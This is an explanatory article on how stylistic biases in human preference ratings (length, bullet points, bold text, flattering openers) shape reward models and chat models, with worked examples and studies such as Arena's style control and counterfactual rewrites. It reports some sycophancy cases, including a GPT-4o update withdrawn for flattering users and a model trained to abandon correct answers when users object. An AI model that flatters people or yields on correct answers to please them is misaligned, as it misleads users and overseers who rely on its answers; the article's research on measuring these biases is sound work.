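# Stylistic biases in the human preference ratings used to train language models

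## How do people's choices between two answers train a language model?

A chat model such as ChatGPT first learns to predict the next word of a text from an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. At that stage it continues text rather than answering questions. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant. In part of that training, a person called a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training on many thousands of these picks shifts the model towards the kind of answer that raters pick. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

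Raters judge style as well as content, so they may choose an answer for its length, bullet points, warmth or confident tone when they would not have chosen it for its content alone. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert lists wordiness, formatting habits and flattery among the biases that pass easily from the data into the trained model.

Developers tolerate this because many requests, such as one for a condolence letter, have no correct answer that a program could check. People can usually tell which of two letters is better, and Lambert points out that they find this far easier than writing a good one.

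### From two answers to a score

Researchers first used the basic method to train simulated robots and game-playing programs, and later to make language models better at summarising text. OpenAI then applied it to a much broader range of requests with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from the language model GPT-3 and had contractors write example answers for it to imitate before collecting comparisons.

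A language model draws each next word at random from a weighted list, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a user types "How long do I boil an egg?" Answer A gives the instructions in two plain sentences: seven minutes in boiling water for a soft yolk and eleven for a hard one, then cool the egg under the tap. Answer B contains the same facts, but it opens with "Great question!", lists the two times as bullets with bold labels, and ends with a wish for a delicious breakfast.

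A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one, without using the model any further. Each pick is a comparison, and a collection of such prompts, answers and picks is called preference data. Ouyang and colleagues gathered theirs faster by asking each rater to rank between four and nine answers, which yields between six and 36 pairs per prompt. They did this for about 33,000 prompts.

The picks then train a second model, the reward model. In InstructGPT this was itself a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it read a prompt and an answer and put out a single number, the score r. To connect scores with picks, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

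P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the plain answer scores 1.0 and the bulleted one 1.5, the difference r_A − r_B is −0.5, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)), or about 0.38. The model therefore predicts that about 38 raters in 100 will pick the plain answer and 62 the bulleted one. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 2*, so scores of 11.0 and 11.5 would give the same prediction. *Lecture 2* also calls the formula a useful approximation and "not a law of nature".

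Training works in the opposite direction, using raters' picks to adjust the scores. Each pick raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the other answer being picked. With the scores above, that probability is 0.62 when a rater picks the plain answer and 0.38 when a rater picks the bulleted one. If 62 raters in 100 pick the bulleted answer, the updates cancel out and it keeps its lead of 0.5.

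Few pairs get close to 100 raters, so the reward model has to estimate the gap from similar pairs. If bulleted answers tend to win on questions about eggs, tax forms and train tickets, bullets will also raise the score on prompts that no rater has seen. Reward models are meant to generalise in this way, but they pick up raters' shared tastes along with their shared standards. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's picks 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters they had trained on. Training on many people's choices largely removes one person's quirks but keeps the preferences that most raters share.

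The last step trains the model that users will talk to, which researchers call the policy. The policy writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage with no human labels, so the reward model replaced the human rater throughout. They also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and how far a stylistic habit spreads depends a good deal on the strength of that penalty.

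The results explain why the method caught on. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they also preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3 itself. Raters who had supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT. But they came from the same vendors and judged answers in the same way, so a taste shared by both groups would have raised InstructGPT's ratings in both tests.

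Many developers now skip the separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) started from the goal just described, a high score minus a penalty for drift, and showed that the best policy for any reward has a known formula. Rearranging this formula shows that, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, an answer's reward is proportional to the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since training began. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on the same pairs. Each update makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the model still ranks the two in the wrong order. In the egg example, training makes B more probable relative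 to A without a separate reward model to score them, and the model still learns any preference for bullets in the raters' choices.

Both routes usually discard the strength of the rater's preference. Rating forms often have five or more options, ranging from "much better" for one answer, through "slightly better" for either, to "much better" for the other. But Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, reports that almost everyone reduces these ratings to chosen and rejected before training. Meta used stronger preferences to set wider score gaps between answers for Llama 2, but stopped doing so for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk. So a rater who slightly preferred an answer for its bullet points counts as much as one who rejected an answer for a serious mistake.

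Slight preferences are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" judgements were inconsistent enough that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. The sample is very small, but the result fits the egg case, where the answers differ in little except manner.

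### Who the raters are and what they see

Contract workers supply most of the data that developers buy. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 of them through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test. These raters mostly judged answers to prompts that other people had written, and had to guess what those people wanted. Two raters agreed about 73% of the time.

Such projects have since grown much larger. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, with more than 40,000 pairs and over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and work experience in software to judge code. They read the conversation so far and two candidate replies, compared the replies on a six-step scale and wrote a sentence or two of justification. They could search the web but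 could not get help from a language model. Three to five people judged each pair. The team then kept the three ratings that agreed best and discarded pairs where even those differed widely, which partly explains the very high agreement it reports. High agreement would not rule out a stylistic bias, since raters who all like bullet points will agree with one another.

Crowdworkers do small online tasks, generally with less screening. In MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, two ordinary crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the subject judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. *ResponseRank* randomly keeps one of the four judgements for its training set, to imitate typical data collection, where one person's choice often decides a pair. Comparisons of longer documents tend to be done with more care. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for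 DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators chose between pairs of research reports without seeing the models' names, and they could not call a tie. A majority of at least three people decided each pair.

On the public website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, volunteers type any prompt, read answers from two models whose names are hidden, and vote. Nobody trains these voters or checks their reasons. They do know what they meant by the question, which a contractor may not, but it isn't settled whether this is an advantage. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the answers, because of the risk of rewarding flattery. Arena now also collects votes on things people can try out, such as websites. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released 6,858 votes between pairs of AI-built websites, and kept only those where the voter had spent between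 one and ten minutes using the sites. Even that short time is probably longer than most people would spend comparing two written answers to a simple question.

Ordinary users also rate answers. ChatGPT has at times shown people two replies and asked which they prefer. More often, a user sees one reply with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and can judge it only against their own expectations. Companies may use these signals to train models or only to test them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports both uses. The company used thumbs and side-by-side preferences to test candidate models on small groups of users, and in April 2025 it added thumbs data as a further reward signal in training an update to GPT-4o. It began withdrawing the update three days after release because the model had become sycophantic.

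These groups prefer different styles. Movva, Milli and colleagues compared seven preference datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026) and found that Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, while raters for two research datasets disfavoured them. Many developers pool such datasets, so they train their models on choices that partly contradict each other.

### Where language models do the judging

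Human choices are slow and expensive to collect. According to Lambert, a small contract costs about $500,000, and the buyer may throw out much of the early data. Many teams therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that picks the better answer in place of a person. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses one for scale and reproducibility, but is not intended to replace human raters entirely.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Most of the preference data for its 7-billion-parameter chat model did not come from human choices, according to a breakdown by Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 pairs of answers from a pool of 23 models. In another 125,000 pairs, a large model wrote one answer and a very small model wrote the other,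 and the large model's answer counted as chosen without any judging. A further 10,000 pairs covered longer conversations. Olmo 3 also uses a language model to score general chat in the later reinforcement learning stage.

Blank and colleagues found that a model can pick up a habit through preference training even if no rater liked it, so an irritating habit in a chat model is not, by itself, evidence about human taste. They measured how often the model gave up a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training, although the pairs contained no examples of this. The large model that wrote the chosen answers gave in far more often than the small model that wrote the rejected ones. When the researchers trained on these two models' pairs with the labels swapped, the rate fell to 0.6%.

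It is hard to say how much of this applies to the leading commercial models. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. But Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, despite having the strongest models.

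### What counts as a stylistic bias

A stylistic bias is a systematic effect of an answer's style on its rating that its content does not explain. One rater's passing whim is not systematic. Accounting for content matters more. If the bulleted answer had also explained how to tell whether an egg is fresh, a rater might have chosen it for that extra fact. Separating the effects of style and content takes statistics or carefully matched answers.

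Raters' choices can reveal a preference for a feature only if the two answers differ in it. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. Two of their seven datasets gave raters the same instructions. One drew its answers from 21 different models, and these differed in style, tone and willingness to answer. The other asked a single model for four answers reflecting different values, and these differed in topic but had much the same style. Choices from the second dataset can therefore teach a model little about whether raters like bullet points.

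The same researchers caution that a feature can predict raters' choices without causing them, and that a model can still learn it. For example, if the better-informed answers in a dataset are also the ones with bullet points, a reward model may learn to score bullet points highly even though every rater was judging the facts.

"Bias" is a statistical term here, and the effect is not always a fault. Someone who is cooking may find bullets easier to follow. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, raters should prefer an answer that is more readable because of its formatting, though correctness matters more, and should lean slightly towards the shorter of two tied answers. A developer would want to keep style that helps the reader in this way.

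The phrase "Great question!" is different. A rater may enjoy it and pick the answer because of it, but the cook learns nothing from it and has a few more words to read.

If the bulleted answer gave five minutes for a hard yolk, its bold labels and tidy layout would still make it look more careful than the other answer, and a rater working quickly might pick it for that reason without checking the time. Training on that choice would make the wrong answer more likely. A HelpSteer3 rater could look the time up, but someone who asked on Arena because they did not know how long to boil an egg would struggle to notice the error. Their vote would be recorded as "B preferred", the same as a vote for an answer whose layout was helpful.

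## How can a taste for style be told apart from a judgement of quality?

To measure how much style contributed to an answer's win, researchers can look for patterns across thousands of existing votes, or they can deliberately change an answer's style and see whether the verdict changes. Existing votes cost little to analyse and cover what people actually ask, but the longer, tidier answers are often better informed too. Changing the style avoids that problem, though it is hard to change a text's style and nothing else.

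### Adding style to the ranking formula

Arena ranks chat models with the same Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use. Each chat model gets one rating, β, for all its answers, and the ratings are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. By August 2024 some rankings looked odd. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although users' anecdotes suggested that Claude was better. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, tested whether style was the reason.

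The group counted four things in every answer: tokens (words or pieces of words), headers, bold phrases and lists. It then added the differences between the two answers to the formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Each z measures how far the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. For length, z is first calculated as (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), and the group then rescaled it so that the four γs are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. It also means that an answer with two bold phrases differs from an answer with none by the maximum of 1, as does an answer with thirty.

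Suppose a concise model has a rating 0.3 higher than a chatty one, but the chatty model's longer, bulleted answers add 0.8 to its score in a typical vote. The concise model is then behind by 0.5 and wins about 38 votes in 100, so a ranking without style terms puts the chatty model first. Adding style terms reverses the order, because the concise model would win about 57 votes in 100 if the answers did not differ in style.

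The fit can separate the effect of style from the effect of the model because a model's answers vary. The chatty model sometimes writes a short answer or is paired with an equally chatty one. If it wins less often in those votes, the fit attributes part of its success to style, and if it wins just as often, to the model alone.

Adjusting for style changed the rankings considerably. GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth to 11th and Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, from sixth to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to tenth, while the top-ranked ChatGPT model stayed first. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first. The size of these shifts also depended on which features LMSYS adjusted for. Claude 3 Opus rose only to 14th when the adjustment covered length alone, but to eighth when it covered only headers, bold and lists.

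Others soon adopted the method. *RSI Arena* (2026) fits the same kind of model to its own votes and reports that Arena has shown the style-adjusted ranking by default since May 2025. *MedArena* (2026) applies the method to clinicians' votes and adds a term for whether an answer cites sources. Calling citations "style" is debatable, because a clinician may use one to check the answer. The regression can't settle that, since it estimates an effect for whatever the researcher chooses to count. Arena has also added terms for sentiment and for factors unrelated to the text. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in one new kind of vote, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each in May 2026. For search models, Arena returned to the plain formula, without style adjustment,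 as the default in August 2025, after noticing that style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

### What the adjustment removes

LMSYS warned that its analysis was "still observational". Nobody had assigned long answers to some voters and short ones to others, so something it had not measured could make answers both longer and better. It gave the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps is longer than one that only states a result, and also more likely to be right. The regression doesn't include correctness as a variable, so it attributes some of the wins due to correctness to length. Adjusting the ranking for length then removes credit for those wins from models that show their reasoning.

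*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a much larger analysis, shows how hard this is to fix with votes alone. It covers 137,113 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. Headers, lists, bold text and length tend to occur together, so an estimate for one means little unless the reader knows what else was in the regression. Fitting five formatting features together instead of one at a time cut the estimates for headers and lists by about 60% each. Leaving out the models' ratings more than doubled the estimate for bold text, because models that use a lot of bold also tend to win for other reasons.

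On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on the style adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. People who already thought GPT-5.3 was the better model would see this as a correction. To test the adjustment without relying on such expectations, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven capability benchmarks that involve no human votes. If the adjustment removed only bias, the adjusted ranking should match the benchmarks better. Adjusting for formatting made the match slightly worse on all seven. None of the differences was statistically clear, and each comparison covered only 10 to 38 models. The results therefore don't show that the adjustment does harm, but they leave the case for it unproven. The researchers recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side.

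Another option is to measure quality directly and include it in the model. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) models Arena votes using a score for each answer's accuracy, from 0 to 10, and 13 features of the response. It also lets users differ in how much they care about each of these, and treats rejecting both answers as a separate choice. Including accuracy keeps the model from crediting length when a long answer won because it was right. But this works only to the extent that the accuracy scores are free of stylistic bias. If bullet points make an answer look more accurate to whoever scores it, part of their effect will be counted as an effect of accuracy.

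### Rewriting an answer twice

Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating bias from quality requires an experiment that changes an answer's presentation while keeping its content fixed. Researchers need counterfactual pairs for this, two versions of one answer that differ in a single feature. Writing thousands of pairs by hand would be slow, so they ask a language model to write them, using instructions such as "make this answer more enthusiastic, but change nothing else".

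When asked to change one feature of an answer and leave the rest alone, language models tend to fix spelling and grammar too. To keep these extra changes from distorting tests of reward models, *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) rewrites every answer twice. The first rewrite removes the feature, or adds it if the answer lacks it, and the second reverses that change. The researchers then compare the two rewrites with each other and ignore the original. Both rewrites have had their spelling fixed, so the effect of the spelling cancels out.

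Here is an invented case, with invented reward model scores. The feature is enthusiasm, and the original contains a typo, "than" for "then".

| Version | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Great question! Boil the egg for seven minutes for a soft yolk and eleven for a hard one, than cool it under the tap. Enjoy your delicious breakfast! | 1.1 |
| First rewrite, enthusiasm removed | Boil the egg for seven minutes for a soft yolk and eleven for a hard one, then cool it under the tap. | 1.0 |
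| Second rewrite, enthusiasm restored | Great question! Boil the egg for seven minutes for a soft yolk and eleven for a hard one, then cool it under the tap. Have a wonderful breakfast! | 1.4 |

The original scores 1.1 and the first rewrite 1.0, so comparing them puts the effect of enthusiasm at 0.1. But the first rewrite also corrected the typo, which had lowered the original's score by 0.3. Both rewrites use "then", so comparing them leaves out the typo's effect and gives 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4. A researcher with only the first rewrite would have concluded that enthusiasm hardly affected the reward model's score.

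Reber and colleagues do this for every answer in a dataset to estimate an average effect. Adding a feature to answers that lack it may not have the same effect as removing it from answers that have it, so they estimate the two effects separately and then average them, weighted by the number of answers of each kind. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost them about $60.

The researchers tested the double-rewrite method, which compares two rewrites of each text, on a feature whose true effect should be close to zero: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. Reward models penalise typos, so comparing the average scores of the two groups made an opening vowel appear to lower the score. Comparing each original with a single rewrite gave the same false result, because GPT-4o fixed the typos as it rewrote. One review scored −7.6 before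 rewriting and −5.6 after each of its two rewrites. As the researchers added more typos, both of these estimates became less accurate, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

The same problem appears in real forum answers, which have no planted typos. One answer about the history of video games began in lower case, with sloppy punctuation, and scored 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, a gain of 0.038. When GPT-4o shortened that version again, the score fell only to 0.147. Length accounted for 0.007 of the gain, and tidying up for most of the rest. Comparing only the first two scores would credit the whole gain to length.

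The cancelling depends on two assumptions. Unrequested changes must be equally likely in both directions of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to that of the feature. The egg example breaks the first assumption slightly because the enthusiastic version is always longer, so some of the 0.4 may be a reward for extra words. The second assumption would fail if, for instance, a reward model penalised typos heavily in a formal answer but not at all in a chatty one.

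Some features are also hard to change by rewriting. When Reber and colleagues asked a language model to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewrite described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". Length is harder still, because a model asked for a longer answer will often add facts, so the two versions also differ in content. The researchers had no objective test of a good rewrite, so they read samples and adjusted their instructions.

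RATE measures what a reward model rewards, which may include features that its raters never preferred. Showing the same pairs to people would test the raters themselves, but it would cost far more than $60. Answers in ordinary comparisons also seldom differ in only one respect, so someone who sees two answers that are identical except for "Great question!" will probably notice the phrase and may guess what the test is about.

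### Finding differences that nobody thought to list

Style regressions and rewrites can only test features that someone has already named, so both miss anything raters respond to that no researcher has thought of. Movva and colleagues, who compared seven preference datasets and found the Reddit users' liking for jokes, built their method to work without a list of features named in advance.

The researchers first turn each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model produces so that similar texts get similar numbers. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's summarizes how the two differ, but in a form people can't read. The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each of these differences from a few reusable components called features. It has 32 features per dataset and uses about four on average for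 any one pair. With so few, the network rebuilds the differences most accurately if each feature represents a difference that recurs across pairs, such as one answer having emojis and the other not.

At this point a feature is only a number, so the researchers give GPT-5 five pairs in which that number is large and ask for a short description of what distinguishes the answers. These descriptions can be wrong even when they sound plausible. To test each one, a second language model, GPT-5-mini, marks which answer fits it better in 300 other pairs. The researchers drop any description whose marks do not correlate with the feature's values.

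Last comes a regression much like Arena's, run separately for each feature:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The equation includes a length term because many features correlate with length. Without this term, several of the strongest "discoveries" would only reflect that one answer was longer. The researchers report the result as a change in win rate, for example that answers with a certain feature win 8 percentage points more often than answers of the same length without it.

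Only the regression, which finds the expressed preferences, uses the raters' choices. The earlier steps find the measurable preferences from the answers alone, so a developer can run them before paying raters. If both answers in every pair give secular advice, for example, the developer can still generate some traditional advice for raters to compare with it.

In the first of three checks on their features, Movva and colleagues used them to predict raters' choices. They measured accuracy by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Across the seven datasets, the features averaged 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model that could use anything in the text. The researchers calculate that the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, with only about four features per pair. This is a good result for a method whose output people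 can read, but it leaves about a third of the predictable part of raters' choices unexplained.

The second check used a dataset in which some raters had written down their reasons. In 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, the stated reason matched at least one of the features active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. A perfect match was unlikely because people are not very good at reporting why they chose something. Finally, three outside researchers looked at 47 features that predicted choices and found all 47 understandable and 41 helpful.

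The method mostly avoids the problem of quality. Movva and colleagues first removed maths, coding and other questions with a correct answer, because correctness might dominate raters' choices on them and embeddings probably do not capture it. For the subjective questions that remained, the regression controls only for length. In one dataset, answers that stressed environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Three-quarters of those raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the topic seemed an unlikely reason. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question. The raters were apparently penalising irrelevance, which is a fair judgement of quality, but the regression alone would not have shown this.

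### Asking a language model to label traits

Unlike discovery, a fixed list of traits allows the same comparison across many datasets and models. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit that has a preset list of 40 traits and can also search for new ones. For each pair of answers and each trait, a language model selects the answer that is, for example, more confident or more polite, or records that the trait doesn't distinguish them. Comparing two answers is easier than giving each a politeness score that means the same thing throughout a dataset.

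The toolkit then compares these labels with the raters' choices. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the language model finds one answer more enthusiastic than the other in 400, and that raters chose the more enthusiastic answer in 260 of those. The trait's relevance is 400 / 1,000 = 0.4. The raters' choices agree with the labels 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa puts this on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

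κ = (0.65 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.3

The toolkit's main measure, strength, is κ multiplied by relevance, here 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. It ranges from −1 to 1. A strength of 1 means that the trait distinguishes the two responses in every pair and raters always prefer the response that has it, while −1 means that they always prefer the other response.

Multiplying κ by relevance to get strength keeps rare traits from dominating. In 10,000 Arena conversations, one answer was more offensive than the other in only 70. Raters chose the more offensive answer so often that κ was 0.74, the highest of any trait, but its strength was only 0.005. Strength is a sensible summary of what a model would mostly learn from a dataset, while κ is also useful for finding rare but dangerous preferences. The toolkit reports both.

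The results depend on the language model that does the labelling, Gemini 2.5 Flash. To check it, two of the researchers labelled ten traits in 101 pairs by hand. When both they and the model found that a trait applied, they agreed on which answer showed it more 88% of the time on average, as often as the two researchers agreed with each other. On which answer was more factually correct, however, the model agreed with the researchers only 64% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 90% of the time. The model also tended to label the longer, better formatted and more confident answer as more correct. Findeis and colleagues think such answers may often be more correct, but that the model's own biases may exaggerate the link. Either way, the model's labels are a poor way to check whether a long answer won because it was correct.

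The toolkit can also compare two models' answers by replacing the raters' choice with a label for which model wrote each answer. When the researchers tried a second labelling model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in this comparison, the difference between two companies' models on a trait typically shifted by around 0.1, and in one case by 0.54. Large differences mostly remained, but a modest one may be due to the choice of labelling model.

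Strength is not adjusted for length or any other trait, so if enthusiastic answers are usually longer, a taste for length will show up as strength for enthusiasm. The toolkit quickly shows what a dataset rewards, which is often what a developer needs to know, since a model trained on the data can learn the pattern whatever its cause. But it is little help in explaining why the raters chose as they did.

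### When length and correctness go together

The invented numbers below show how much the cause can matter. Two groups of raters each judge 1,000 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer. Each cell gives the number of pairs and how often the raters picked the longer answer.

| Which answer is correct? | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the longer one | 500 pairs, longer picked 400 times (80%) | 300 pairs, longer picked 264 times (88%) |
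| Both or neither | 400 pairs, longer picked 200 times (50%) | 400 pairs, longer picked 260 times (65%) |
| Only the shorter one | 100 pairs, longer picked 20 times (20%) | 300 pairs, longer picked 96 times (32%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 pairs, longer picked 620 times (62%) | 1,000 pairs, longer picked 620 times (62%) |

The naive estimate uses only the bottom row, and there the groups are identical. Both seem to have the same liking for long answers.

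Group 1's raters did not prefer longer answers. When the two answers were equally correct, they chose the longer one half the time. The longer answer won more often overall because it was the only correct one in 500 pairs, while the shorter answer was the only correct one in 100. Group 2's raters chose the longer answer 65% of the time when the two were equally correct, although longer answers in their pairs were correct no more often than shorter ones. Both groups cared equally about correctness, as being the only correct answer multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about four in each.

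A regression with length as its only feature would give both groups a coefficient of about 0.49, and *Feedback Forensics* would give length a strength of 0.24 in both. Adding correctness to the regression would lower the length coefficient to zero in Group 1 and raise it to 0.62 in Group 2. Counterfactual pairs would also separate the groups. Given an answer and a padded version that adds no information, Group 1 should split evenly and Group 2 should pick the padded version about 65% of the time.

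The naive estimate can also understate a bias. Suppose only the shorter answer had been correct in 500 of the pairs Group 2 judged, and only the longer answer in 100. With the same tastes, the raters would have picked the longer answer 508 times in 1,000, and the naive estimate would have missed almost all of a real bias.

Filling in the left-hand column requires checking 2,000 answers for each group. This is feasible, though tedious, for answers about boiled eggs, but not for condolence letters, where the tone that a regression would count as style is a large part of what makes the letter good.

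## Do raters favour long and heavily formatted answers?

On average, raters tend to choose longer answers and those with more headings, lists or bold text. This is true of users of a company's chat app, Arena's volunteers and raters following written instructions, but the strength of the preference varies a good deal between these groups, and some raters prefer plain paragraphs.

### The first evidence on formatting

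Researchers studied the effect of length before they looked closely at formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined seven features: length, lists, bold text, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. They compared how common each feature was in the chosen and rejected answers in four preference datasets.

In a dataset of almost 50,000 votes by people on Arena, the chosen answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. People also tended to choose answers with lists, bold text, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. In two other datasets, where GPT-4 made the choices, it usually favoured these features more strongly than people did. It also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as its judge, the chosen answers averaged 325 words and the rejected ones 239.

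These averages can't separate style from quality. To isolate formatting, Zhang and colleagues removed individual features from answers and had GPT-4 Turbo and six open models compare the versions with and without each feature, using 200 pairs per feature. With ties counted as half a win, so that 50% meant no preference, GPT-4 Turbo favoured the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 76% of the time. People did not judge these pairs, so the study's evidence about human raters is only correlational.

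The researchers also measured how little biased data it takes to make a reward model favour lists or bold text. They first deleted every training pair that contained a list. A reward model trained on the rest favoured lists 51% of the time, close to neutral. They then added pairs in which the chosen answer had a list and the rejected answer was the same text without it. Adding 0.7% of such data, a few hundred pairs, raised the figure to 77.5%, and even 0.14% raised it to 71.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate at which the reward model favoured bold from 57.5% to 88%.

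The planted pairs were unusually clear because the answer with the list won every time, little else differed, and no other training pair involved lists. Real votes are noisier, so a few hundred of them would probably teach a reward model less. But real datasets contain far more pairs in which one answer is more heavily formatted than the other.

### How large is the preference?

Markdown is a set of typed symbols that chat interfaces display as headings, lists and bold text. Movva and colleagues found that Markdown formatting distinguished the two answers in 45% of the Arena pairs they studied. Answers with it won 19 percentage points more often than equally long answers without it, so a formatted answer would get about 60 of every 100 votes against an otherwise equal plain one.

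Findeis and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. Of the traits they measured in 10,000 Arena conversations, structured formatting had the highest strength, at 0.17, followed by verbosity at 0.16. A strength of 0.17 means that the more structured answer won about 17 more times than it lost in every 100 pairs. The two figures can't be added together, because structured answers are often long. Factual correctness had a strength of only 0.11, but this doesn't show that voters cared more about layout than about facts, because strength is lower for traits that seldom differ between the two answers, and the labels for correctness were unreliable.

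The preference for lists was much stronger in Community Alignment, a dataset whose answers all came from a single model, than in Arena. Movva and colleagues found that when one answer used paragraphs and the other bullet points, the paragraphs won only about 26 votes in 100, a win rate 48 points lower than that of the bullet points. The preference may be weaker in Arena because it pairs answers from different models, and differences in their quality decide many votes regardless of layout. Answers from a single model may differ less in quality, so layout can decide more of the votes.

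Community Alignment's raters also disagreed about bullet points more than about any other feature. The researchers estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs, and the preference varied with age, education and gender. A model trained on all the votes will learn the majority's layout and use it for everyone.

Votes on Arena come from people who visited a website to compare models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers people who were already using a chat app. The app occasionally offered them a comparison in the middle of a conversation, between the model they had been using and another, with both names hidden. They could decline before seeing the answers. Most were casual voters, with about 60% making three comparisons or fewer. They were young (median age 31) and well educated, and their prompts were mostly everyday questions and conversation.

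An answer that was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The remaining 13% or so were presumably ties, which the app allowed. These raw rates are for a very large gap, around 1,500 words, and are not adjusted for which models wrote the answers. Scale AI also fitted a ranking formula that, like Arena's, includes terms for style. Length and formatting still raised an answer's chance of winning, though Scale AI cautions that something it did not measure could explain part of this.

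Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, from first to fourth in the ranking, and controlling for Markdown alone moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. Scale had shown o3's answers as the model produced them, often without Markdown, so o3 had probably lost some votes because its answers looked plain.

Users also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale suggests they took the wait as a sign of more careful thought. The team at Compar:IA, a French arena, suspected that slow answers would lose votes. Neither team ran an experiment on waiting time, so Scale's estimate could reflect some other difference between fast and slow models.

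Compar:IA is useful because its users mostly write in French and need no account, and many schools and universities use it. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, warn that voters may favour longer, more confident, more conversational or emoji-filled answers over equally informative ones, and that some may vote without reading both answers carefully, but they give no measured effect. A later analysis by Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent estimated the effects of formatting, but the estimates varied too much between regressions to give a single figure for France.

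### Are people less swayed than machines?

Many developers use language models as judges, so it matters whether the models' preferences match people's or exaggerate them. In MultiPref, people and a language model judged the same set of about 10,000 pairs of answers. Findeis and colleagues calculated the strength of each trait separately for experts, ordinary crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo. They split the judgements from each human group into two sets, so each of those groups has two figures per trait.

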